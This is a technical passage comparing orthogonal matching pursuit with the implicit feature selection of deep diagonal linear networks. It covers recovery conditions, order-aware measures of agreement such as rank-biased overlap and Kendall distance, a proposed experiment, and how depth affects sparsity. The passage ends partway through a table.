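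OMP also favours longer features on unscaled data, but users commonly scale the features first. Comparing OMP on scaled features with a network trained on unscaled ones would mix the effect of scale with the effect of the selection rule.

In an experiment by Pesme and Flammarion, differences in scale led the network to pick up features that the target did not depend on. There were six examples and six features, and the target depended on only one feature, whose variance was a tenth of the others'. Several coefficients rose and then returned to zero during training, sometimes more than one at once. If the features had all had length 1, OMP and the network would both have finished in one step, because no other feature can be as strongly correlated with the target as the one that generates it. Burger and colleagues proved this one-step result for the path the network follows.

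### Starting weights

A deep diagonal network's final support can depend on its starting weights, which OMP does not have. In the four-feature problem, Zhao and colleagues halved the L1 penalty on feature 1 by hand, which changed the support from {3, 4} to {1, 4}. A depth-3 network would have the same halved penalty if feature 1 started from weights twice as large as the others'.

Changing one feature's initial weights can change which other feature the network selects. Suppose the three weights of each feature start at $(s, s, 0)$, with $s$ tiny, so that the positive and negative thresholds are equal. If feature 1 starts at $(2s, 2s, 0)$ instead, its thresholds are halved and it enters at time 0.5 instead of 1. By then feature 3 has accumulated only 0.35 and would need another 6.5 units of time to enter, whereas feature 4 needs 3.6. Feature 4 therefore enters second, and because features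 1 and 4 fit the data exactly, feature 3 never enters.

| Method | Order of entry | Final coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| OMP, unscaled features | 1, 2 | (1.33, −0.67, 0, 0) |
| Network, equal starting weights | 1, 3, 4 (1 drops out) | (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20) |
| Depth-3 network, feature 1's weights doubled | 1, 4 | (1.00, 0, 0, −0.71) |

Zhao and colleagues also varied the starting weights of a depth-3 network with eight features and three examples, at an initialization scale of about $10^{-4}$. When they multiplied one feature's starting weights by five, that feature emerged first, as their theory predicted. In another run, they started two weights of each feature at the same value and the third at zero. Training then ended at the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm rather than the sparser vector that had generated the data.

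### When the two methods agree

With orthogonal features the two orders are the same, because adding one feature does not change the residual correlation of any other. For nearly orthogonal features, the result of Pesme and Flammarion requires two conditions. Suppose an exact fit $\beta^*$ has $r$ nonzero coefficients. The features satisfy the restricted isometry property with constant $\delta$ if, for every set of up to $2r$ of them, the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products, divided by the number of examples, lie between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. Sort the true coefficients by size, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between neighbours, including the gap between the last one and zero. If $\delta < \sqrt{2} - 1$ and

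$$5\,\delta\,\|\beta^*\|_2 < \Delta/2,$$

the true features enter the network one at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest, and none drops out. OMP produces the same order under these conditions, because the residual correlation of each unused feature stays close to its true coefficient.

The conditions are strict. For true coefficients 3, 2 and 1, the constant $\delta$ must be below 0.027, so every set of six features must be very nearly orthogonal. The condition fails if two true coefficients are equal in size.

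A weaker condition makes the supports agree without fixing the order. Let $I$ be the true support and let $a_j$ be the coefficients that best approximate a false feature $j$ by the true ones. Tropp's exact recovery condition requires $\|a_j\|_1 < 1$ for every false feature. As long as a method has used only true features, its residual is a combination of them, which gives

$$u_j = a_j^\top u_I, \qquad S_j = a_j^\top S_I .$$

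The first equation implies that $|u_j|$ is smaller than the largest residual correlation among the true features, so OMP never selects feature $j$. The accumulated correlations of the true features never exceed 1 in absolute value, so the second equation implies that $|S_j|$ stays below 1 and feature $j$ never enters the network. Tropp proved the result for OMP, and Burger and colleagues proved it for the accumulated-correlation rule.

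The three-feature example has no false features, so it trivially satisfies this condition, but OMP and the network still select the features in different orders. If both methods recover the true support in an experiment, that is therefore weak evidence that they select features by the same rule.

### Resetting the unused weights

Pesme and Flammarion remark that always leaving a saddle along the steepest downward curvature would give OMP, which is easy to check at depth 2. An unused feature with small weights $a$ and $b$ changes the loss by about $-u_i ab$, so the most negative curvature along its weights is $-|u_i|$. At depth 3 and above, the second derivatives for unused features are zero at the saddle, so curvature can't be used to choose between them.

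Training departs from this rule because the unused weights have different sizes when it reaches the saddle. Resetting the weights of every unused feature to their common starting value after each refit removes that difference. It sets their accumulated correlations to zero, so feature $i$ then takes time $1/|u_i|$ to enter, and the feature with the largest $|u_i|$ enters first. In the three-feature example, the waiting times become 3.33 for feature 2 and 2.50 for feature 3, so the network chooses feature 3, as OMP does. In the four-feature problem, the network would select features 1 and 2, again like OMP.

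Burger and colleagues also say that the two methods differ because OMP in effect resets the accumulated correlations at every step. Resetting the network's unused weights reproduces only OMP's selection rule. Features already in use still cannot change sign during a refit, so the whole path matches OMP's only if no refit would require a sign change. Resetting could also serve as a test, because if it changes the order in which a trained network learns its features, the original order depended on growth from earlier phases.

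*Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues, 2022) proposed a practical method that uses a similar idea to select a neural network's input features in rounds. In each round, the features already selected enter the network at full strength, while a trainable score scales down each of the others. After training, the method selects the feature with the highest score and begins the next round.

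They proved that a simplified version for linear regression is equivalent to OMP, provided that all features have length 1 and no two tie. In this version, the coefficient of each unselected feature is a product $w_i\theta_i$ of two trainable numbers, as in a depth-2 diagonal network, and the loss includes a penalty proportional to $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_i^2 + \theta_i^2)$. The minimum of that expression for a given product is $|w_i\theta_i|$, so the penalty acts as an L1 penalty on the unselected features. Each round therefore solves a lasso problem in which the selected features are not penalized. As the penalty weakens, the selected features keep their full least-squares coefficients until the first new feature enters. That feature has the largest correlation with the residual, so OMP would select it too.

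The same product of weights thus leads to L1 minimization in ordinary training and to OMP in this procedure. The outcomes differ because each round of the procedure solves a new problem and stops penalizing the features already chosen. In the three-feature example, feature 2 enters the ordinary lasso when feature 1's coefficient is only 0.25. If that coefficient were at its full value of 1, feature 3 would enter instead.

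The theorem covers a method that finds the exact minimum in each round, which differs from the version people would use on a neural network. To save time, Yasuda and colleagues trained a single model, divided the training into parts and selected one feature in each. With 50 features selected on each of six datasets, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including adaptations of OMP. These results support selection in rounds as a practical technique, but they don't show that ordinary training selects features this way.

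### Recovering sparse solutions

The exact recovery condition gives OMP and L1 minimization the same guarantee, but it is a worst-case condition. Moeller and Zhang use a result of Tropp's to explain that if the condition fails for some support, OMP chooses a false feature first for some target with that support. The network makes the same first choice but can remove the feature later.

Burger and colleagues built an extreme example in 50 dimensions. The target is an equal mixture of two features, and the dictionary also contains 50 decoys. Each decoy is almost, but not exactly, parallel to OMP's residual at one of its steps, so selecting it never completes the fit. OMP keeps selecting decoys and needs 50 steps to fit the target, which gives the least sparse solution possible. The accumulated-correlation rule also begins by selecting decoys, but only three. The two true features are never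 the best match but always a fairly good one, so they keep accumulating correlation. They reach the threshold together at the fourth step, and the decoys drop out.

Random features are much easier for OMP, and a rough calculation gives the number of examples it needs. Suppose the features are independent random directions of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, and the target combines $k$ of the $d$ features. While OMP has selected only true features, its residual does not depend on the false ones. The correlation of a false feature with the residual, scaled to length 1, is then roughly normal with variance $1/n$, and the largest of about $d$ such values is near $\sqrt{2\ln d/n}$. If the true features are nearly orthogonal, at least one has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ or more. OMP therefore chooses correctly when

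$$n \gtrsim 2k \ln d .$$

For 10 true features among 1,000, this is about 140 examples. The real number is somewhat higher because 10 random features are not quite orthogonal with so few examples. With 140 examples, the coherence of such a dictionary would be about 0.44, so Tropp's coherence guarantee would cover a support of only one feature. *Beyond Nyquist* (2009) credits Gilbert and Tropp with an early analysis of OMP for simple problems of this kind.

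L1 minimization also needs a number of examples that grows like $k \log d$, but the two methods' guarantees cover different targets. The calculation for OMP assumes that nobody chose the target after seeing the features, whereas the restricted isometry property lets L1 minimization recover every sufficiently sparse target from the same features. Moeller and Zhang call OMP's known guarantees under that property "rather weak". When no sparse exact fit exists, OMP has the advantage of a known bound on its squared error relative to the best possible. Yasuda and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether the lasso has such a bound.

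In experiments, whether OMP or L1 minimization recovers the sparse solution more often depends on the sizes of the true coefficients. Burger and colleagues generated random problems with 128 examples and 512 features, of which between 10 and 60 were true features. When the true coefficients were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, OMP succeeded more often than L1 minimization and took fewer steps. When every true coefficient was 1 or −1, OMP's success rate fell sharply, while L1 minimization's stayed almost the same and was clearly higher. L1 minimization's success depends on which coefficients are nonzero and on their signs, not on their sizes. OMP benefits from unequal sizes because it can find the strong features first and remove their contribution before looking for the weak ones.

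Strong overlap between features also hurts OMP. In a model of medical imaging data with 62 very similar features, two of which made up the signal, L1 minimization found exactly those two, while OMP used 12. With slight noise, L1 minimization used 2.3 features on average and OMP used 5.0. *Beyond Nyquist* similarly gives the practical rule that greedy methods work well when the solution is extremely sparse, and that L1 methods are usually more powerful otherwise.

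Moeller and Zhang came closest to isolating the effect of the selection rule. Their greedy method keeps OMP's refit but selects features by accumulated correlation. On random problems with 200 examples and true coefficients of 1 or −1, it found sparser solutions than OMP, though not quite as sparse as those from L1 minimization. However, coefficients of equal size are the hardest case for OMP, so the benefit may be smaller when the sizes vary.

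## How to measure agreement between two selection orders

Gissin and colleagues found that OMP and a diagonal network chose similar features, although the two methods follow different rules. This is partly because the study's similarity score ignores the order of selection whenever both methods find the right features.

### The experiment with random dictionaries

In an appendix, Gissin and colleagues generated random sparse approximation problems with 1,000 features (atoms) in 80 dimensions. For each sparsity level $k$, they drew a random hidden vector with $k$ nonzero coefficients and used those coefficients to combine the features into a target. They ran OMP on the target and trained a depth-5 network in the two-sign form, with an initialization scale of $10^{-4}$ for each fifth power and a learning rate of 0.003.

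They then took the first $k$ features chosen by each method and computed the fraction that appeared in both sets. At sparsity level 3, for example, they compared the first three features from each. They averaged this fraction over 100 runs per level. They counted a feature as chosen by the network once the absolute value of its coefficient passed "some small threshold", which the appendix does not specify.

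The two methods chose very similar features when $k$ was small, and the overlap fell as $k$ grew. Gissin and colleagues concluded that the deep model approximates OMP's behaviour. They attributed the differences at larger $k$ to the network's finite initialization scale and learning rate.

That explanation is plausible. In this network, a coefficient's rise from 0.01 to 1 takes about 6% of its total waiting time. If two features' accumulated correlations are within 6% of each other, the second starts growing before the first has removed its share of the target. If the $k$ true coefficients are evenly spaced between zero and the largest, the top two differ by a fraction $1/k$, which drops below 6% at about $k = 17$. With more features, more of them grow together, and the network no longer resembles an algorithm that finishes each refit before choosing the next feature.

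But the overlap could also fall because OMP can no longer find the true features or because the two selection rules differ. Smaller initial weights would not remove either cause.

### Why high overlap says little about order

In this experiment, $k$ is both the number of true features and the number of choices compared. If both methods choose the $k$ true features first, their overlap is 1 even if they choose them in opposite orders. More generally, if a fraction $a$ of OMP's first $k$ choices and a fraction $b$ of the network's are true features, the overlap is at least $a + b - 1$. Two methods that are each 90% correct must therefore overlap by at least 80%.

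Both methods should find the true features easily when $k$ is small. The rough condition for OMP on random features, $n \gtrsim 2k \ln d$, puts its limit near

$$k = \frac{80}{2 \ln 1000} \approx 5.8 .$$

With fewer than about six features, high overlap mostly means that both methods solved the problem. With more, OMP increasingly selects false features, and one different choice changes the residual for every later choice. The overlap would then fall even if the network's initial weights were infinitesimal.

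Random features in 80 dimensions overlap enough to change the order of selection without affecting recovery. The typical inner product between two of them is about $1/\sqrt{80}$, or 0.11. Suppose a target has correlations 1.0, 0.9 and 0.85 with features 1, 2 and 3, and feature 1 has inner product 0.11 with feature 2 and −0.11 with feature 3. After both methods select feature 1, the residual correlations are 0.79 for feature 2 and 0.96 for feature 3, so OMP selects feature 3. In the limit of vanishing initialization, feature 2 would take another $0.1/0.79 = 0.13$ units of time to enter the network and feature 3 would take $0.15/0.96 = 0.16$, so the network selects feature 2. At $k = 3$, this pair of orders would get a perfect score in the experiment despite the different second selections.

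Chance cannot explain the high overlap, since two random sets of $k$ features from 1,000 share a fraction $k/1000$ on average, which is only 2% at $k = 20$. But random selection is a very weak baseline, because any sensible method will prefer features that correlate with the target. A stronger baseline ranks all features once by their initial correlation with the target and takes the top $k$, with no refitting. For five true features with equal coefficients, a rough calculation suggests that about four of the top five would be true. This ranking would therefore overlap by about 80% with any method that recovers the support, greedy or not.

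The published curve also does not follow a single selection path, because each value of $k$ uses new hidden vectors. The result at $k = 10$ therefore does not show what happened to the first five choices on those problems. To compare orders, an experiment has to keep the problem fixed and vary only how many choices it compares.

### Measures that take order into account

Let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the first $k$ features chosen by two methods on the same problem. The overlap at level $k$ is

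$$o_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k} .$$

Plotting $o_k$ for every $k$ gives an overlap curve. In the earlier three-feature example, the network and OMP produced the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, so the curve is 1, 0.5, 1. The experiment as designed would record only the last value.

Even on a fixed problem, the overlap at a single level can be misleading. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* gives two hypothetical orders of ten features, one beginning 9, 7, 2, 1, 3 and the other 3, 7, 9, 10, 2. Their overlap is 0.67 at level 3, 0.5 at level 4 and 0.8 at level 5. Someone who looked only at level 4 would conclude that the orders had little in common, although they share four of their first five features.

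The simplest summary of the curve is average overlap, the mean of $o_k$ over the first $K$ levels:

$$\text{AO}_K = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} o_k .$$

Early choices count most because a feature that both methods choose first contributes to every level. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, proposed a similar distance for comparing search engines. They noted that comparing only the final sets would treat two top-10 lists as very close even if one were the reverse of the other.

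Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap, which gives each level less weight than the one before:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p) \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1} o_k , \qquad 0 < p < 1 .$$

A small $p$ puts most of the weight on the first few choices. With $p = 0.9$, levels 1 to 10 receive 65% of the weight. The sum runs to infinity, but the levels after $K$ have a total weight of only $p^K$, so a partial list gives upper and lower bounds on it. This is useful for networks because training may stop before many features have entered.

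Another approach is to count the pairs of features that the two methods put in opposite orders. For complete lists, this count is the Kendall distance. Fagin and colleagues extended it to lists of only the first $k$ choices by treating missing features as coming after the listed ones. Each pair of features drawn from the two lists then falls into one of four cases.

- *Both features are in both lists.* The pair adds 1 if the orders differ and 0 otherwise.
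- *Both are in one list, and only one of them is in the other.* The pair adds 1 if the first list puts the missing feature ahead, and 0 otherwise.
- *Each list has a different one of the two.* The pair adds 1.
- *Both are in one list and neither is in the other.* The second list gives no information about their order, so the pair adds a chosen penalty $q$ between 0 and 1.

Setting $q = 1/2$ gives the average distance over all ways of completing the lists. Two lists with nothing in common have distance $k^2 + qk(k-1)$, which can be used to normalize the result.

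Fagin and colleagues show that this distance can violate the triangle inequality. The list (1, 2) is at distance 1 from (1, 3), and (1, 3) is at distance 2 from (3, 4), but the distance from (1, 2) to (3, 4) is $4 + 2q$. So even if the network is close to the lasso and the lasso is close to OMP, the network may not be close to OMP. Experiments that compare more than two methods should therefore measure every pair directly.

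Kuncheva's index corrects the overlap for chance. With $d$ features in total, it can be written as

$$I_k = \frac{o_k - k/d}{1 - k/d} .$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. The correction matters a great deal with few features but hardly at all with 1,000, where an overlap of 0.5 at $k = 20$ becomes 0.49. The table gives all these measures for the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2. The value for rank-biased overlap assumes full agreement after level 3.

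| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap at levels 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Average overlap | 0.83 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 0.875 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 0.955 |
| Kendall distance, all three features | 1 (maximum 3) |
| Kendall distance, first two, $q = 1/2$ | 1 (5 for disjoint lists) |
| Chance-corrected overlap at level 2 | −0.5 |

The first three measures make the two orders look similar, but the orders differ as much as two orders of three features can when the first feature is the same. The overlap at level 3 has to be 1 because there are only three features, and any two pairs from three features share at least one. The corrected value is negative because random pairs would overlap more, by 0.67 on average.

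The first level is also uninformative when comparing OMP with a network, because both choose the same first feature by construction if all starting weights are equal and small enough. Average overlap gives this level the same weight as every other level, and rank-biased overlap gives it the most weight. If two long lists share only their first feature, their rank-biased overlap is 0.69 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.26 with $p = 0.9$. It is better to start the average at level 2 and show the full curve beside it.

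### When a network has chosen a feature

OMP adds one feature at each step, so its order is clear. A network's coefficients change continuously, so researchers have to decide when a feature counts as selected, such as when its coefficient crosses a threshold. The formula for a coefficient in terms of accumulated correlation shows how much the threshold can matter. For a depth-5 network with a scale of $10^{-4}$, it gives the following values.

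| Coefficient threshold | Accumulated correlation, as a share of the limiting value |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a threshold of 0.001, a feature counts as chosen when it is only three quarters of the way to entering the model, and it may never get further. Suppose the target is exactly feature 1, and feature 2 has inner product 0.9 with it. While feature 1 grows, feature 2 accumulates correlation 90% as fast, so its coefficient is about 0.004 by the time feature 1 fits the target. A threshold of 0.001 would record feature 2 as the network's second choice even though the model doesn't need it, whereas a threshold of 0.01 would exclude it.

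A high threshold instead misses features whose fitted coefficients are small. The best threshold also depends on depth and initialization scale, because the same coefficient corresponds to a different share of the accumulated correlation in each network. An experiment should repeat the comparison at several thresholds. For a diagonal network with equal starting weights, it can also count a feature as chosen when its accumulated correlation reaches, say, 99% of the limiting value.

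Ties can also distort the comparison. If a program saves the coefficients only every thousand steps, several features may cross the threshold between two saves. Breaking these ties by feature number can make two methods look more alike than they are, because the same arbitrary order enters both lists. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found this inflation in search-engine rankings when they broke ties by document number.

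Ties can be treated in three ways. The original treatment, from Webber and colleagues, assumes that tied items really occupy the same rank. The second treats a tie as missing information and averages over all possible orders of the tied items, which suits comparisons with a reference ranking. The third also treats ties as missing information but corrects the score for how much is missing, which suits comparisons without a reference.

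The second treatment fits a comparison with OMP, because the network's features did cross the threshold in some order that the program failed to record. It does not require listing every order. If a tied group occupies ranks $t$ to $b$, each feature in it counts as

$$\frac{k - t + 1}{b - t + 1}$$

of a feature at any level $k$ from $t$ to $b$. Suppose OMP selects 1, 3, 2, and the network selects feature 1 first, with 2 and 3 tied. At level 2, each tied feature counts as half, so the overlap is $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. This is the average of the two possible values, 1 and 0.5. Under the original treatment, the network has three features at level 2 and OMP has two. They share two, giving $2 \times 2/(3 + 2) = 0.8$.

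A network can drop features it selected earlier, so its first $k$ choices may not be the $k$ features it ends up using. In the earlier four-feature problem, OMP selected features 1 and 2. The network selected 1, then 3, then 4, and dropped feature 1. Comparing the first two choices gives an overlap of 0.5, which is the chance level for pairs from four features. Comparing the final supports gives 0. An experiment should report both overlaps, because the first measures agreement in the selection rule and the second measures agreement in the solution.

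Supports can also differ in size once features drop out, but Kuncheva's index requires sets of equal size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 existing measures and found that none had all five properties they wanted, including a correction for chance and the ability to handle sets of different sizes. Their alternative starts with $M$ selected sets. If a fraction $f_i$ of them contain feature $i$, and the average set has $\bar{k}$ features, the stability is

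$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d} \sum_i \frac{M}{M-1} f_i (1 - f_i)}{\frac{\bar{k}}{d}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{k}}{d}\right)} .$$

The numerator measures how much the selection of each feature varies between sets, and the denominator is the variation expected from random selection. When all sets have the same size, the measure equals Kuncheva's index averaged over all pairs of sets. For the final supports {1, 2} and {3, 4} it equals −1, the lowest possible value for two sets.

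### Baselines for the comparison

An overlap of 0.7 with OMP could be high or low, depending on how much the network's own selection order varies between runs. Kuncheva ran forward selection ten times on a set of emails described by 57 features, scoring each candidate feature on random splits of the training data. When each score was averaged over 100 splits, all ten runs chose the frequency of the dollar sign first, but agreement dipped after that. Averaging over only 10 splits made the runs less consistent. Two runs of the same algorithm can therefore differ because of noise in the selection criterion.

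The network in the random-dictionary experiment starts with equal weights, so if it trains on the whole problem at every step, changing the random seed on a fixed problem has no effect. But networks with random starting weights need this baseline. At depth 5, the accumulated correlation a feature needs is roughly proportional to $w_0^{-3}$, where $w_0$ is its starting weight, so a 10% larger weight lowers the requirement by about 25%. Two such networks could therefore choose features in quite different orders on the same data.

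Nogueira and colleagues give confidence intervals for stability and tests of whether it exceeds a given value or differs between two algorithms. These tools suit repeated runs of one method. When comparing the network with OMP and with the lasso on the same problems, one should instead analyse the difference in overlap on each problem, since some problems are easier for every method.

The version of LARS that follows the lasso path is a second baseline. Its selection order matches the network's limiting order when Berthier's condition holds and the lasso solution is unique.

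The most useful reference is the inverse scale space method of Burger, Möller and colleagues, because it exactly computes the limiting path of a network with equal starting weights. Comparing a trained network with this path therefore measures the effect of finite initial weights and finite steps. Comparing the path with OMP measures the effect of the selection rule and does not require training a network.

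An easy first check would be to run OMP and the inverse scale space method on the random problems from the original experiment. If their overlap falls with $k$ about as fast as the published curve, the difference between their selection rules would be enough to explain the published decline. If their overlap stays high while the network's overlap with OMP falls, Gissin and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger. They published their code, so a new comparison could use the same problems and threshold.

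### An experiment to separate the explanations

A more decisive experiment would use problems where the selection rules often disagree. It could use 1,000 features of length 1 in 80 dimensions, arranged in groups of ten, with an inner product of about $\rho$ between features in the same group. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.8 would make the features overlap more without changing anything else. Some of the true features should share a group, because OMP and the network tend to differ most when a feature overlaps with one already in use.

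The number of true features should be fixed separately from the number of choices compared. For example, a problem with 5 true features and another with 15 could each give an overlap curve from level 2 to level 20. Using the same true coefficients for every value of $\rho$ would make the curves easier to compare. All features in the network should start with equal weights, and the learning rate should be small enough that halving it does not change the selection order.

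For each problem, the experiment would compute the selection orders from OMP, LARS and the inverse scale space method, then train the network repeatedly with smaller and smaller initial weights. If the network differed from OMP only because its initial weights were not vanishingly small, their overlap would rise towards 1 as those weights shrank. If the network selects features by accumulated correlation, its overlap with OMP should level off below 1, and its overlap with the inverse scale space method should rise towards 1.

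| What the network follows | Overlap with OMP as the scale shrinks | Overlap with inverse scale space as the scale shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Current residual correlation | Rises towards 1 | Approaches the overlap between the two reference methods |
| Accumulated correlation | Approaches the overlap between the two reference methods | Rises towards 1 |

For diagonal networks, theory already predicts the second row in the limit. The experiment would show how small the scale must be for that limit to be a good approximation, and how much of the disagreement at a scale of $10^{-4}$ comes from the selection rule.

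Shrinking the initial scale makes training longer, especially in deeper networks. Lowering the initial coefficient from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ roughly doubles the waiting time at depth 2, but multiplies it by about 22 at depth 3 and 250 at depth 5. Depth 2 therefore needs the least training time at very small scales, though its features separate least clearly at any given scale. A program can avoid storing tiny weights by tracking the accumulated correlations and calculating the coefficients from them.

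Average scores could hide which method the network follows, because OMP and the inverse scale space method will often choose the same feature. A more direct test is to find the first step in each problem where the two methods choose different features, and record which method the network agrees with. If the network favoured neither method and always picked one of the two features, 100 such problems would give about 50 choices for each, with a 95% range of roughly 40 to 60. The analysis should also count cases where the network picks a third feature, since these suggest finite-scale effects or a poor threshold.

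Near-ties should be analyzed separately in this test. If two features would enter the limiting network at times 1.30 and 1.31, a real network will bring them in almost together, and their order is little evidence of which selection rule it follows. Grouping the problems by the gap between the two entry times would show whether the network reliably selects by accumulated correlation when the gap is wide. A network whose unused weights are reset after every refit could act as a control, because it should select the same feature as OMP unless a refit requires a sign change.

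Negatively correlated features, the setting of *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, would make a useful second control. No feature drops out in that setting, so the order of first entry is the order in which the support grows. A disagreement with OMP therefore could not come from how the experiment handles dropped features.

The first version should use noiseless targets. Li and colleagues showed that training a diagonal network on noisy data has to stop early for the network to remain sparse, so noise would make the result depend on the stopping time as well as the selection rule. Once the noiseless comparison is clear, adding noise would show whether the two rules still lead to different choices before training should stop.

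## Whether more depth gives sparser solutions

Increasing the depth from 1 to 2 makes a diagonal network's solutions sparser. Whether a depth-5 network ends with a sparser solution than a depth-2 network depends on the loss, the noise and whether training penalizes large weights.

The sparsest exact fit does not always have the smallest L1 norm. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the target is (1, 1). Features 1 and 2 fit it with coefficients (1, 1, 0), which have an L1 norm of 2. Feature 3 alone also fits it, with coefficients (0, 0, 2.5), but their L1 norm is 2.5.

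### Regression from small weights

With squared error and equal, vanishing starting weights, a diagonal network of depth 2 or more ends at (1, 1, 0), because the limit is the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues called it surprising that this limit does not change with depth. Zhao and colleagues proved that at depth 3 and above, unequal starting weights replace the L1 norm with a weighted L1 norm, which is still convex. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) lists this as a shortcoming of relying on implicit bias, since with squared error it cannot produce the nonconvex penalties that favour sparsity more strongly than L1.

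Extra depth does bring a network closer to the L1 limit when the initial weights are small but not vanishing. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, worked out how much closer. Let $g$ be the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm, assumed unique, and let $I$ be its support. Their result depends on the constant

$$\rho = \max_{h \ne 0,\; Xh = 0} \frac{-\sum_{i \in I} \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\, h_i}{\sum_{i \notin I} |h_i|} ,$$

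which is always below 1. It measures how much L1 norm the features in the support can save for each unit of coefficient that the others take on. When $\rho$ is close to 1, some other exact fit has almost the same L1 norm as $g$. If every coefficient's two powers start at $\varepsilon$, the distance between the trained solution and $g$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{1-\rho}$ at depth 2 and in proportion to $\varepsilon$ at depth 3 and above. Matt and Stöger also proved matching lower bounds, so the difference between the depths is real and does not come from a loose proof.

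Two problems, each with one example and two features, show the size of the effect. $\rho$ is 0.5 for input (2, 1) with target 2, and 0.9 for input (1, 0.9) with target 1. The L1 solution to both is (1, 0), so feature 2 should end at zero. Solving the growth equations with an initial coefficient of 0.0001 gives feature 2's actual final coefficient.

| Depth | Feature 2 when $\rho$ = 0.5 | Feature 2 when $\rho$ = 0.9 |
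|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

At $\rho = 0.9$, the depth-2 solution isn't usefully sparse, even though its initial coefficient is small. Reducing feature 2's learned coefficient to 0.01 would take an initial coefficient of about $10^{-20}$ at depth 2, but only about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ at depth 3. Adding more layers helps less and less, because for small $\varepsilon$ feature 2's learned coefficient is at least $\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ at any depth.

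These rates look milder than the earlier result of Woodworth and colleagues, which requires exponentially small initial weights at depth 2. With 100 features and a minimum L1 norm of 10, their condition guarantees a norm within 10% of the minimum only if the initial weights are below $e^{-100}$, about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. That condition has to cover every problem of a given size, including those with $\rho$ near 1. For one fixed problem, the error falls as a power of the initialization scale, but the exponent can be close to zero.

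In Woodworth and colleagues' sparse regression simulations, how small the initial weights had to be depended on the amount of data. Near the smallest number of examples at which L1 minimization works, the weights had to be extremely small, but slightly more data allowed much larger ones. Training is slow to leave its starting point when the initial weights are small, so the researchers suggested using the largest initial scale at which the trained model still predicts well.

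Bartolomaeus and Rauhut showed that taking finite steps has the same effect on the solution as slightly changing the initialization, and that this change vanishes as the steps shrink.

### Noisy data and early stopping

If the targets contain noise, an exact fit has to reproduce the noise, which usually takes as many features as there are examples. The exact fit with the smallest L1 norm is then a poor estimate of a sparse true solution, so training has to stop before it reaches that fit.

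*Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019) analysed this for depth 2. Suppose the features are nearly orthogonal, the smallest true coefficient has size $b$, and the noise gives each feature a correlation of at most $z$. A true feature then accumulates correlation at a rate of at least about $b - z$, and a false one at a rate of at most about $z$. If $b > 2z$, every true feature enters before any false one, and for a period the network has exactly the right support. In the paper's default simulation, with 500 examples, 10,000 features and noise of standard deviation 1, $z$ is about 0.2. The condition therefore holds if the true coefficients are above about 0.4, and in the simulation they were all 1.

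Their theorem for $k$ true features among $d$ requires:

- a restricted isometry constant of at most order $1/\sqrt{k}$, with an extra logarithmic factor if the true coefficients differ greatly in size;
- initial weights no larger than about $(\epsilon/(2d+1))^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the precision wanted;
- a step size of at most 1/20 divided by the largest true coefficient;
- a stopping time of order $\log(1/\alpha)/(\eta b)$ steps, where $\alpha$ is the initial weight and $\eta$ the step size. If $b$ is below the noise level, the noise level replaces it.

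The coefficients of irrelevant features then stay below $\sqrt{\alpha}$, and with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ examples, the squared error is of order $k\sigma^2 \log d / n$. No method can guarantee a better rate over all such problems. When the true coefficients are large enough relative to the noise, $\log k$ replaces $\log d$, so adding irrelevant features no longer increases the error bound. The lasso does not improve in this way, because a penalty large enough to exclude all the irrelevant features also shrinks the true coefficients.

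Vaškevičius and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with a variant that gradually raises the step size for small coefficients. On easy problems, it matched least squares on the true support. They chose its stopping time with a validation set but used the true coefficients to choose the lasso's best penalty, which favoured the lasso. The isometry condition requires about $k^2$ examples, though their simulations suggest that a number proportional to $k$ is enough. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) also combined a product of two weights with early stopping for noisy data.

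Li and colleagues extended the theory to greater depths. They replaced restricted isometry with the stricter but easily checked condition that the coherence is at most of order $1/(kr)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest true coefficient. The guaranteed error rate, $k\sigma^2 \log d / n$, is the same at every depth, but training reaches it more easily in deeper networks.

The evidence that deeper networks can start from larger coefficients comes mainly from simulation. With 500 examples, 3,000 features, five true coefficients of 1 and an initial coefficient of 0.002, training failed at depth 2 but recovered the true features at greater depths. The theorem gives weaker support. Some of its upper limits on the initial coefficient loosen with depth, but the strictest by far in this simulation is $(\epsilon/(d+1))^4$, about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, which is the same at every depth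 and close to the limit in the depth-2 theorem. Deeper networks can still start from larger weights under this limit, because at depth 10 a weight of 0.018 produces a coefficient that small. The theorem also requires a step size smaller than the initial coefficient when the true coefficients are at least 1, but the simulations used much larger steps.

To study the stopping time, Li and colleagues counted the iterations that gave a good solution, using 100 examples, 200 features and a step size of 0.01.

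| Depth | Good iterations, initial weight 0.005 | Good iterations, initial coefficient 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
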